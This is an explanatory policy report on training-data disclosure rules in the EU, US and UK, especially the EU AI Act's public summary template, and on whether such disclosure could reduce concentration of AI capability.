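# Training-data transparency rules and the concentration of AI capability in the EU, US and UK

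## AI concentration and the idea of training-data disclosure

Training-data transparency rules require the makers of artificial intelligence (AI) models to disclose what data they trained their models on. The European Union and California have adopted such rules, and the United Kingdom has put off its decision. Most arguments for the rules concern copyright and consumer protection, but another concerns competition. A few companies build the most capable models, and most of these companies disclose little about their data. If that secrecy helps keep rivals out, requiring disclosure might let some in.

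The EU's rule covers "general-purpose AI models", which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of such a model. ChatGPT, the product people use, combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. EU law refers to the "provider" that places a model on the market, while US laws refer to the model's "developer".

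### How developers train a model

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Developers first collect text and other material, clean it, remove duplicates and split the text into tokens, which are short fragments of words. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond in a helpful or appropriate way. Post-training refines it, partly by showing it examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program or a human judge rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

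The stages of training use very different amounts of data, as shown by Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the version with 7 billion weights was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training and another 150 billion in an intermediate stage. Post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion, under one per cent of the total. But the volume of data is a poor guide to its importance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A disclosure rule limited to pre-training would therefore cover nearly all the tokens but could miss much of what distinguishes one developer's model from another's. "Training data" here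 means the material used at every stage.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores 13 companies on how much they disclose, sorts the sources of training data by how developers acquire them. Almost every model learns from public material, which developers download as ready-made datasets or scrape with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. The supply of such material is close to its limit. Developers also buy licences from news publishers and online platforms, on terms that outsiders rarely see. Some train on what users type into their products. Developers pay people to write new examples, and they generate synthetic data, which is material produced by software, often another AI model.

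These sources differ in how easily a newcomer could get them. A start-up can download the same public dataset as Google, but it does not have the conversations of several hundred million users, and it cannot use data that another company has licensed exclusively. Synthetic data can help newcomers through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have used as few as 1,000 such examples to fine-tune a highly capable model. Distillation needs an existing "teacher" model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, but it helps followers catch up cheaply.

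Besides data, training needs computing power, or "compute". Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The unit measures work done, and it is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is:

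training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

The six is the sum of roughly two operations per weight for each token to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the smaller Olmo 3 model this gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5.93 × 10^12), or about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, as reported by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. That is about 400 times as much. Several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model is presumed to need closer oversight. Such thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate compute before training starts, while a model's capabilities can be tested only once it exists.

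### Market concentration, capability concentration and systemic risk

Complaints about "concentration" in AI run together things that can come apart. Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of the sales or inputs in a market. Capability concentration means that a few developers hold the most capable models, whatever their share of sales. Systemic risk, in the EU's AI Act, is neither of these. It is a risk specific to the most capable models that can spread harm widely across the EU market and society. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same phrase for the effects of widespread AI use, such as lost jobs, so the term needs care.)

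In 2023, Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). That market is concentrated by any standard, but Nvidia sells to competing developers, and its share of chip sales does not show how many of them can build a leading model.

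In 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos models only to a select group of companies, citing cybersecurity. A model that most customers cannot buy adds little to its maker's market share, but it gives very few companies access to a powerful capability. The OECD treats the case as a competition problem because the chosen partners gain an advantage that their rivals cannot buy.

Systemic risk can exist without concentration. Suppose fifty developers each released the weights of a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. No firm would dominate, but the danger would be greater than if one cautious company held the only such model, because nobody can recall open weights after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily. The aims of disclosure can therefore conflict, since whatever helps more developers reach the frontier reduces capability concentration but may increase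 systemic risk.

Market concentration is hard to measure for AI models, though it sounds like the easiest of these to measure because competition authorities have calculated market shares for decades. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers turnover, the number of tokens processed, downloads and web traffic, and finds it difficult to get data that cover the whole market and can be added together. For example, one download of a model might serve a hobbyist for an afternoon or a bank for a year, and the developer might earn no revenue from either. Thomas concludes that where market shares fail as a measure, authorities have to examine the effects on competition directly.

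### Where the industry is concentrated

The OECD divides the AI industry into layers: chips, cloud infrastructure, data, models, and applications. Its findings differ sharply by layer.

The layers that supply computing power are concentrated, and figures newer than the OECD's mostly confirm this. The OECD brief puts the three largest cloud providers at 74% of the world market in 2023. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure services in the second quarter of 2026. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, so they are weak evidence of a decline. Both also include computing unrelated to AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

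Nvidia's share of GPUs leaves out chips that companies design for themselves. Epoch AI found that Google held the most AI compute at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own chips. Owning compute is also different from using it to build leading models. By another Epoch AI estimate, OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at that date. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies that rent it out. A newcomer with money can rent compute too, but a few providers set the terms, and some of them build competing models.

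The market for models is more active. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also tracks the AI Economic Frontier, the set of models that offer the best performance at each price. Eight developers now have a model on it, compared with two developers three years ago, and a model typically stays on it for only a few months.

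The rise from two to eight does not directly measure capability concentration. A cheap, modest model is on this frontier if no model of the same quality costs less, so the eight developers may not all have the most capable models. The brief still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China. A lower price per token also does not guarantee a lower bill, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens for each task. Still, a fivefold fall in price within about two years is hard to reconcile with developers colluding to keep prices high.

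The OECD gives no market share for data, and it is not obvious what such a share would measure. It instead lists risks, including exclusive partnerships that lock rivals out of good data and feedback loops in which a popular product collects data that improves it. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition*, an earlier OECD paper (2024), also named access to quality data and computing power as potential barriers to entry, meaning costs or obstacles that new competitors face and established firms do not. Competition agencies have since examined these concerns in more detail. In the application layer, the main concerns are default settings, bundling with existing products and the difficulty of switching. The same few companies often operate in several layers, so strength in one can carry over into the next.

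It is uncertain how concentrated AI capability will become. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sketches four futures that depend on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to build them. In the "Big AI" future, each generation needs more compute, more proprietary data and more money than the last. In another, training costs fall sharply and many companies catch up. The case for treating data as a competition problem is much stronger in the "Big AI" future, though even there data is only one of the obstacles.

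### Disclosure as a remedy

Most leading developers have moved little towards openness on their own. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models after release. Their average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions and raised the standard, so some of that drop may reflect a harder test. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and withheld the figure a year later. Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about its data either. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish weights, yet they score in the bottom half.

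The competition argument for mandatory disclosure is that a rival that knows which sources a leading developer used can look for the same sources or for substitutes. Publishers can also see who uses their work and bargain with more than one buyer, and competition agencies can spot exclusive deals that they would otherwise miss. Wan and colleagues count promoting competition among the reasons for transparency, and the OECD recommends better market transparency. However, legislators wrote most disclosure laws mainly with copyright and consumer protection in mind. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the published summary of training content directly after the duty to have a copyright policy, and California's law is largely about telling consumers what went into the products they use. Copyright disputes can involve large sums. Anthropic agreed in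 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Disclosure laws may still benefit competition, but as a by-product of their other purposes.

How disclosure affects concentration depends largely on who receives it, and on whether they receive the training data itself or only information about it. The AI Act requires a public summary, which rivals can read. Under *Article 53*, providers must also keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Article 53* page also mentions companies that intend to build the model into their own systems as recipients of information.

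Disclosure only to a regulator can protect trade secrets (information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret), but competitors learn nothing from such disclosure. They can learn from public disclosure, but mostly to the extent that it reveals what the developer would rather hide. Developers will therefore resist disclosure most where it might do most for competition.

Giving outsiders access to training data is a different remedy from describing it. Wan and colleagues score developers separately on whether they disclose the size of their data, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description is full enough for an outsider to replicate the dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) shows how detailed a description can be. For the intermediate stage of training, it lists every source with its number of documents and tokens, down to a set of synthetic mathematics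 problems that supplied 0.9% of the mix. Its developers also release the datasets, so a newcomer can start from the same material.

If a company trains a model on its users' conversations, rivals could learn from a public summary that it used them, and a regulator could learn how many it used and how it filtered them. The rivals would still not have the conversations. They would need a licence, an order compelling the company to share them, or several hundred million users of their own to produce similar data.

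## What competition agencies have said about data and concentration

In 2023, competition agencies in the EU, UK and US began to study generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. They came closest to a common position on 23 July 2024, when the heads of four agencies signed the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*. The signatories were Margrethe Vestager for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Jonathan Kanter for the US Justice Department and Lina Khan for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They treat large-scale data as an input that a few companies could come to control, but they do not ask developers to disclose it.

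### The joint statement of July 2024

The statement concerns "foundation models", a term that covers much the same systems as the AI Act's general-purpose AI models. Vestager and colleagues see three risks. A few companies could control the specialised chips, computing power, data and technical expertise that developers need. Large digital companies could use their existing power, for example over how software reaches users, to stop AI from disrupting them. Companies could also use partnerships and investments to undermine or absorb potential rivals.

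The agencies also set out three principles. Fair dealing means companies with market power should not use it to exclude rivals. Interoperability means AI products and their inputs should work together, and the agencies promise to closely examine any claim that this would harm privacy or security. Choice means customers should be able to switch, and writers, artists and publishers should have more than one buyer for their work. If only a few developers buy training material, they can hold down what they pay for it, a form of market power called monopsony.

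Disclosure would help with that last problem, but the statement discusses information only under consumer protection, where it says that consumers should know when and how the products they use employ AI. It also warns that companies may deceptively train models on consumers' data, and that training on business customers' data could expose commercially sensitive information.

The joint statement does not mention the AI Act, which the EU had published eleven days earlier and which requires a public summary of training content. Competition agencies have some reason to be wary of transparency, because rivals that know too much about one another's prices and plans find it easier to collude. But a list of training sources is very different from a list of prices. The agencies may simply have regarded disclosure as a matter for copyright and AI legislation.

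The statement was not binding, and each agency kept its own powers. The CMA (2024) said on the same day that signing it did not affect its merger reviews of Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection, or of Amazon's deal with Anthropic.

### The British and American studies

The CMA's work comes closer to the language of disclosure, because one of its principles is "transparency". The review behind the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) began in May of that year, after the government asked regulators in a white paper how they could support AI development. JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' articles, lists the CMA's seven proposed principles: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. In April 2024 the CMA merged flexibility into choice, leaving six, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models*.

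According to the CMA's *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, its transparency principle means that consumers and businesses have the right information about the risks and limitations of models. A developer could satisfy this by publishing how often its model makes mistakes, without naming its sources of training data. The CMA covers data in its access principle, under which developers should have ready access to data, computing power and expertise without undue restriction.

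By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. Its *AI Foundation Models* (2024) counts more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia, and warns that companies could restrict rivals' access to compute, data or expertise. To address this risk, the CMA announced an investigation of cloud services, a study of AI chips and a review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, but no measure specifically about data.

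In a June 2023 blog post, FTC staff named data, talent and computing power as the essential building blocks of generative AI. They argued that control over data could create barriers to entry even when a company had collected it responsibly, but added that holding a lot of data is not in itself unlawful.

In January 2024 the FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand non-public information from companies, to study three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion and had received rights to consultation, some exclusivity and sensitive technical information, while the AI developers had committed to spend billions on their partners' cloud services. The study settled little about data. In its summary, the FTC mentions that partners could exchange data,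 and it lists the effect of large datasets and licensing deals on other developers as a question for future work.

### Which positions survive in late 2026

Vestager, Kanter and Khan have all left office. The CMA's web page for the joint statement showed no revision as of March 2026, but that doesn't mean the statement still guides the agencies' decisions. Their actions since then are better evidence of what they believe.

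The Commission followed the joint statement with a policy brief on generative AI in September 2024. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026), a study for the think tank Centre for European Policy, describes two formal investigations that the Commission opened in December 2025. One concerns Meta's decision to bar rival AI providers from WhatsApp's business tools. The other concerns whether Google used material from publishers and YouTube creators on unfair terms while stopping rival developers from training on YouTube. The Google case applies the concern about control of data to a specific company. The CMA closed its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025 because it found that Microsoft did not have de facto control of OpenAI. That finding does not affect the CMA's principles on data.

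Of the competition agencies, the FTC has changed most. According to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*, which cites WIRED, the agency has removed at least three AI posts from Khan's time as chair, including one on open-weight models. Its 2023 post about data seems to have stayed online until at least April 2026.

Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, was a commissioner when it released the partnerships report. The FTC announced that all five commissioners had voted to let staff issue it, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected to the section on what the partnerships might do to competition. He advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because the study was quick, covered only five companies and did not claim to analyse competitive effects. He still shared much of the staff's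 concern, and wrote that the FTC must make sure that large technology companies do not control AI innovators in order to blunt competition.

More recently, Ferguson has warned that regulation could limit competition. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports a September 2026 speech in which he responded to AI companies that want both new rules and permission to coordinate with competitors. "They're asking for barriers to entry," he said, stressing that this was his personal opinion. Three years earlier, FTC staff had used the same phrase to describe control over data. His suspicion may not extend to disclosure rules, however, because he was talking about regulation that leading companies ask for, and most of them keep their training data secret.

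Ferguson's own views may also matter less than they once would have. Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities* reports that a Supreme Court decision has weakened the agency's independence from the White House, whose policy is to remove obstacles to AI. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* describes an early result, the FTC's cancellation of a 2024 consumer-protection order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. The FTC did open an investigation into leading AI companies in September 2026, but Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms*, gives its purpose as accountability and consumer safety.

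### How data could keep rivals out

The agencies' papers contain most of an argument that data protects established developers from competition. The argument starts with the difficulty of assembling the large and varied dataset needed to build a model from scratch. FTC staff say this is easier for established companies because they have gathered data from their own users for years, especially if they run big platforms, and have had time to develop their own scraping tools. Newcomers are likely to struggle most in fields such as healthcare and finance, where little data is widely available and regulation is stricter.

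Exclusive deals can widen the gap. If a developer buys the sole right to train on a large archive of medical journals, rivals cannot use the archive at any price. The CMA says a company might restrict an input this way to stop others from building a competing model, or to protect a related business, such as a search engine, that a rival's model might threaten. A company with these motives could sensibly pay more for exclusivity than the archive adds to its own model, because it also benefits from denying the archive to rivals.

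Data from users can then make an early lead grow. A developer learns from users' conversations where its model fails and trains on them, and the better product attracts more users. The CMA also describes a longer loop through other products. A company with privileged access to a leading model builds it into a service that generates rich data, the service gains users, and their data helps improve later models.

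The strength of such a loop depends on how quickly extra data loses its value. If conversations beyond the first ten million barely improve a model, a newcomer needs only ten million to catch up with a company that has billions. But the market could tip to one provider or a few if additional conversations remain useful.

The last part of the argument, which the agencies only hint at, is that a company that starts scraping the web today gets a poorer collection than one that started in 2020. Early developers copied the web when few sites tried to stop them. The CMA noted that by April 2024 some developers had given website owners ways to refuse. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2026 article by Abbott and Marar from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues against the whole theory but accepts two of its facts. Developers have already used a high proportion of public data,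 and a growing share of online content is AI output, which can make models worse if they train on it.

A developer may also have to pay copyright holders. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement came to about $3,000 per work, which implies some 500,000 works. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had unlawfully reproduced song lyrics by memorising them. Küsters and Kullas fear that such costs could be too high for smaller developers and European start-ups.

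This last part is weaker than it looks, because early developers are now paying too. Anthropic's settlement covered past copying, and the Munich ruling went against OpenAI. The more early developers have to pay for past copying, the smaller their advantage over newcomers. Newcomers can also download Common Crawl, a free archive with data from 50 billion web pages.

### The argument that data is not a barrier

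Abbott and Marar disagree with the agencies partly about what a barrier to entry is. They reject the usual definition, a cost that only newcomers face, and count a cost as a barrier only if it hinders entry and consumers would be better off under a policy meant to fix it. They see the price of data as a capital cost like any other, which investors will cover if the business is promising.

A licence that every developer can buy at the same price is not a barrier under either definition. Scraping that was free in 2020 and is expensive now is a barrier under the usual definition, but under Abbott and Marar's it counts only once someone has shown that a remedy would do more good than harm, so their conclusion about barriers already includes a judgement about regulation.

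Their evidence on entry does not depend on the definition. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had produced models that beat the original GPT-4, which had led by a wide margin the year before. Google and Meta had far more user data than OpenAI when ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI still overtook them, so stocks of user data evidently did not decide that contest. The count of laboratories is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 was 20 months old by then. It shows that many developers can reach an old frontier, but not how many can reach the current one.

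Abbott and Marar also cite chatbot market shares from December 2025, when ChatGPT had 61.3%, Google's Gemini 14.6% and Microsoft's Copilot 12.6%. They take Gemini's small share as a sign that Google's data gave it no decisive advantage. But ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on OpenAI's models, so chatbots built on one developer's models had almost three-quarters of the market. The feedback argument concerns the conversations that users have with these chatbots.

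On feedback itself, they reply that people do not choose a chatbot because their friends use it, the way they might choose a social network, and that having the right data matters more than having a lot. In their example, a face-recognition system will work better in a diverse city if it learns from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one race or sex. They are surely right about that, but newcomers may still be unable to get the right data. FTC staff worried that in healthcare and finance, the most suitable data is the hardest to collect.

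The agencies expect synthetic data to ease shortages, but they acknowledge that it inherits the flaws of its source and that too much of it can degrade a model. Küsters and Kullas cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that fine-tuned its R1 model mainly on synthetic data, including 600,000 examples of reasoning. They add that reinforcement learning needs carefully built tasks more than it needs additional web data, so having scraped the web early is less of an advantage than it was.

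Abbott and Marar accept that control over data can be harmful. US antitrust law could already hold a dominant developer liable for buying exclusive rights to a dataset in order to shut out competitors, unless it had a legitimate justification or rivals could find a substitute at little cost. They want agencies to bring such cases when the harm appears, and they oppose forcing companies to share data because that gives companies less reason to collect it. That objection hardly applies to disclosure rules, which let developers keep their data to themselves. Their other objection, that the fixed costs of compliance burden small firms most, does apply. Enforcement after the event also depends on somebody knowing about the deal, and a rival that loses access to an archive may never learn who bought it or on what terms.

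The Centre for European Policy's study assesses each layer of the industry separately, and its conclusion about models matches Abbott and Marar's. In March 2024, Küsters and Kullas had described a market in which the winner takes most, but less than two years later they found real competition. Anthropic had 42% of the market for AI coding tools, twice OpenAI's share, and on some benchmarks the gap between closed models and open-weight ones had shrunk from 8% to 1.7% in a year. They consider computing power the most serious bottleneck and think the risks in AI services have grown. Their concern about data has increased only modestly and remains moderate.

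They nevertheless argue that competition among models does not make intervention unnecessary. Models compete, they say, because several well-funded companies have so far been able to get chips, data and talent, and that could change. The study advises agencies to worry less about data than about the other layers, but later says that exclusive licences "create permanent cost asymmetries for new entrants".

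The prices they report do not resolve this. Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year, and OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. Ten licences at the *Times* price would cost $200–250 million a year, about 40 times the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model. Either licences are now a much bigger obstacle than computing power for an efficient newcomer, or a newcomer can build a good model without them. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot tell from its success which is true.

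Some concentration may have nothing to do with inputs. Küsters and Kullas cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models and handles about 1% of the market. Closed models accounted for 80% of use there at an average of six times the price of open ones, and customers often chose them even when an open model was both cheaper and better. Habit, trusted brands and a customer's history with a chatbot, which currently cannot be moved to a competing service, can all protect a leader whose data gives it no advantage. Küsters and Kullas suggest that dominant platforms might have to let users export that history. The disclosure they want is of performance and cost, so that customers can compare models.

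### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Both studies accept that there are many models, so counting them will not settle whether data is a barrier. A better test would be for a developer to train two models with the same design and amount of compute, one on the disputed material and the other on the best substitute a newcomer could obtain. If the models performed equally well, Abbott and Marar would be right about that material. Otherwise, the developer would need to estimate the cost of closing the gap in some other way. Training on a tenth, then half, then all of a company's user conversations would show how quickly the value of additional conversations falls, and so settle the feedback argument.

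Projects such as Olmo 3 release everything researchers would need to run this experiment with public and synthetic data, but researchers can't run it with conversations that only a few companies hold. Those companies have little reason to publish a result that might lead to regulation.

Researchers can also test whether data is a barrier by studying what happens when a platform shuts out crawlers or a publisher grants an exclusive licence. They can compare how the excluded developers' next models do on questions that depend on the lost material with how they do on other questions. If data is a barrier, those developers should fall behind in that field and stay behind; otherwise, they should find substitutes within a generation or two of models. It would also help to know why some companies never got as far as training a model, since studying the seventeen laboratories that overtook GPT-4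 cannot show what stopped the others.

The simplest evidence is in the data licences, which state whether the deal is exclusive, how long it lasts and whether the owner may sell the same archive to others. Reported prices show none of this. The FTC could order developers to hand over their licences, as it did with the partnership documents, and would then know which archives are closed to newcomers.

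## The EU rule: a public summary of training content

Since 2 August 2025, providers that place a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission has since listed more competitive markets among the rule's aims, but very little of the form providers fill in serves that aim.

### Article 53(1)(d) and Recital 107

Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to "draw up and make publicly available a sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template from the AI Office. The article does not define "sufficiently detailed".

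Recital 107 comes closest to a definition. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons. They create no duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) reproduces Recital 107 in full. Under the recital, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights under EU law. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". For example, a provider could list its main datasets and describe its other sources in prose. The summary should also take due account of the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

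The EU's instructions for the summary are hard to follow all at once. A photographer who suspects that a company copied her pictures needs to know whether it trained on those pictures, or at least on material from her website. If the summary is broad but not detailed, she may learn only that the company trained on a billion photographs from the web.

The AI Office consulted the public in 2024 and received more than 430 responses. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a set of slides from a January 2025 meeting, reports that rightsholders and campaign groups wanted providers to disclose every work, while AI companies opposed naming individual works or web addresses and giving exact proportions. The AI Office proposed disclosing "the ingredients but not the secret recipe". After comments from 111 organisations and public bodies, the European Commission published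 the final template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Providers must use the template, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### What providers must fill in

The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone holds rights in the data. It leaves out material that a finished model only looks up while answering a question.

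In the first part, the provider identifies itself, the model and any existing model it built on. It then ticks the types of content it used, which the template calls modalities, and chooses one of three size ranges for each. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of 10,000, so it would include both the smaller Olmo 3 model, with about 6 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 2 billion. For images, the dividing lines are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. The provider also describes the kinds of content (fiction, news or source code, for example) and the languages, and gives the date of its most recent data.

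The second part covers data sources, beginning with public datasets, which third parties compile and anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link to each "large" dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data the provider used for a given type of content. For example, a provider that took 8 trillion tokens of text from public datasets must name each dataset that supplied more than 240 billion tokens, and can describe the others in general terms. At most 33 datasets can exceed the 3% threshold, so the list for text will always be short. Providers may not split a dataset to get below the threshold.

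Snapshots of Common Crawl, the free web archive, count as public datasets. A developer that gets all its web pages from Common Crawl must therefore name the archive and explain broadly how it selected data from the archive, but does not have to list any websites.

The template requires providers to disclose much less about private data. If a provider has licensed material from rightsholders or their representatives, it answers "yes" and ticks the types of content. It does not name the licensors or give the size, price or length of any deal. OpenAI could cover its whole agreement with News Corp by ticking "yes" and "text". For private datasets from other sources, such as data brokers, the provider names only those that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.

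Providers answer two yes-or-no questions about user data: whether they trained on people's exchanges with their AI model, and whether they trained on data from their other products, such as email or social media. A provider that answers "yes" describes the products in general terms, without giving data volumes. Data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose is exempt.

For synthetic data, the provider must name any general-purpose model on the market whose outputs it trained on. It must also give information about any unreleased models it used this way, including a general description of their training data where copyright holders or others need it. Without this requirement, a company could train a private model on pirated novels, have that model write stories, and declare only the stories. Using AI to clean or label existing data does not count as creating synthetic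 data. The final category covers everything else, such as books the provider scanned itself and examples it paid people to write.

The third part of the template covers how providers handle the data. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining, unless the copyright holder has made a rights reservation, also called an opt-out. A common way to opt out is robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Providers must describe which opt-out methods they respect and state whether they have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes commitments on opt-outs.

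Providers must also describe in general terms how they avoid or remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works. The January draft covered any content that the provider considered unwanted. The final version covers only illegal content and expressly excludes data choices that make a model more capable. A developer therefore does not have to disclose its quality filters, although they may matter as much as its data sources.

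### The list of scraped domains

The most detailed requirement covers data that a provider scrapes from the web or has someone else scrape for it. The provider must name its crawlers, give the period of collection, and describe the kinds of site the crawlers visited and how they behave when they meet a paywall or an opt-out. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it used, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. A domain is a name such as "example.com", so a blog on a large hosting service may appear only under the service's name.

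A large provider that scraped 2 million domains must list 200,000 of them. It can leave out the other 1.8 million, which may hold a lot of text. Suppose the provider collected 4 trillion tokens and a fifth came from the unlisted domains. Those domains would have supplied 800 billion tokens, an average of about 440,000 each, or several novels' worth. A novelist's own site could easily be missing from the list, even if she posts her books there.

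Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The 1,000-domain cap applies once a firm has scraped more than 20,000 domains, so a small firm that scraped 2 million lists 1,000 instead of 100,000. This gives newcomers an advantage, since a start-up can read 200,000 domain names in a large rival's summary and reveal only 1,000 of its own. In the January draft, small firms lost this concession if their model was in the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The final template does not contain that exception.

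A rightsholder whose domain is not listed can ask the provider whether it used the site. The European Commission recommends that providers answer in good faith, but they do not have to.

It is also unclear how to calculate the 10%. The January draft required a separate list for each type of content. The final text requires providers to list the top 10% of all domains "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that this could mean one list per type or a single combined list, and that nobody knew how to measure the size of the content. The Commission was preparing guidance at the time. Its FAQ only repeats the 10% figure.

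The choice of measure could change which sites appear on the list. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Zuzanna Warso of the digital policy think tank Open Future worries that text-heavy sites would fill a combined list and crowd out the specialised sources from which a model learns about images and video. The opposite could happen if providers rank sites by file size. An hour of video can take up a gigabyte, the size of about a billion characters of plain text, so a site with a few films would outrank a newspaper's archive. Warso fears that companies will pick whichever measure reveals the least.

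### Trade secrets and the dispute over detail

The final template is less demanding than the January draft in most respects.

| Information | European AI Office draft, January 2025 | European Commission template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | Number of tokens or bytes, images, or minutes | One of three ranges for each type of content |
| Public datasets | Total size; names of those above 5% of the category | Names of those above 3% for any type of content |
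| Licensed data | Size for each type of content | Yes or no; types of content |
| Other private datasets | Total size; list of those above 5% of the category | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped domains | Top 10% for each type of content | Top 10%, "in a representative manner" across types |
| User data | Size; list of services | Yes or no; types of content; general description of services |
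| Synthetic data | Size; name of the model | Types of content; names of released models and information about others |

The sizes in the draft template would have let anyone work out how much of a model's data came from licences, scraping or users. The final template gives only a broad size range for all sources together. Two providers could fill it in identically even if one took 1% of its text from users and the other took half. The threshold for naming public datasets became stricter, but providers have the least reason to hide these sources.

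In its notice, the Commission explains that providers must give specific details only where someone needs them to exercise a right under EU law in a meaningful way. Naming public datasets reveals little because they are already public. For licensed data, providers only have to tick a box, because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That makes sense for copyright, since a newspaper already knows it has sold a licence. But a start-up that wants the same archive needs to know whether the licence is exclusive, and a second newspaper would like to know how much the first one was paid.

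The notice is less persuasive on the mix of sources. In the version the Commission approved on 24 July 2025, the supporting footnote cites no European Court of Justice (ECJ) case and contains only a leftover drafting note, "Ref to ECJ case-law aligned with this approach".

AI companies had argued that too much detail would harm their competitive advantage and create security weaknesses. An attacker who knew which small sites a developer copies might plant misleading text on them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include leading AI developers, published its own template three days before the AI Office presented its draft. CCIA's *AI Transparency* (2025) proposes that companies disclose the types of data, the main sources and how they select and use the data. The association's first principle is that transparency must not compromise trade secrets, confidential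 business information or the safety of models.

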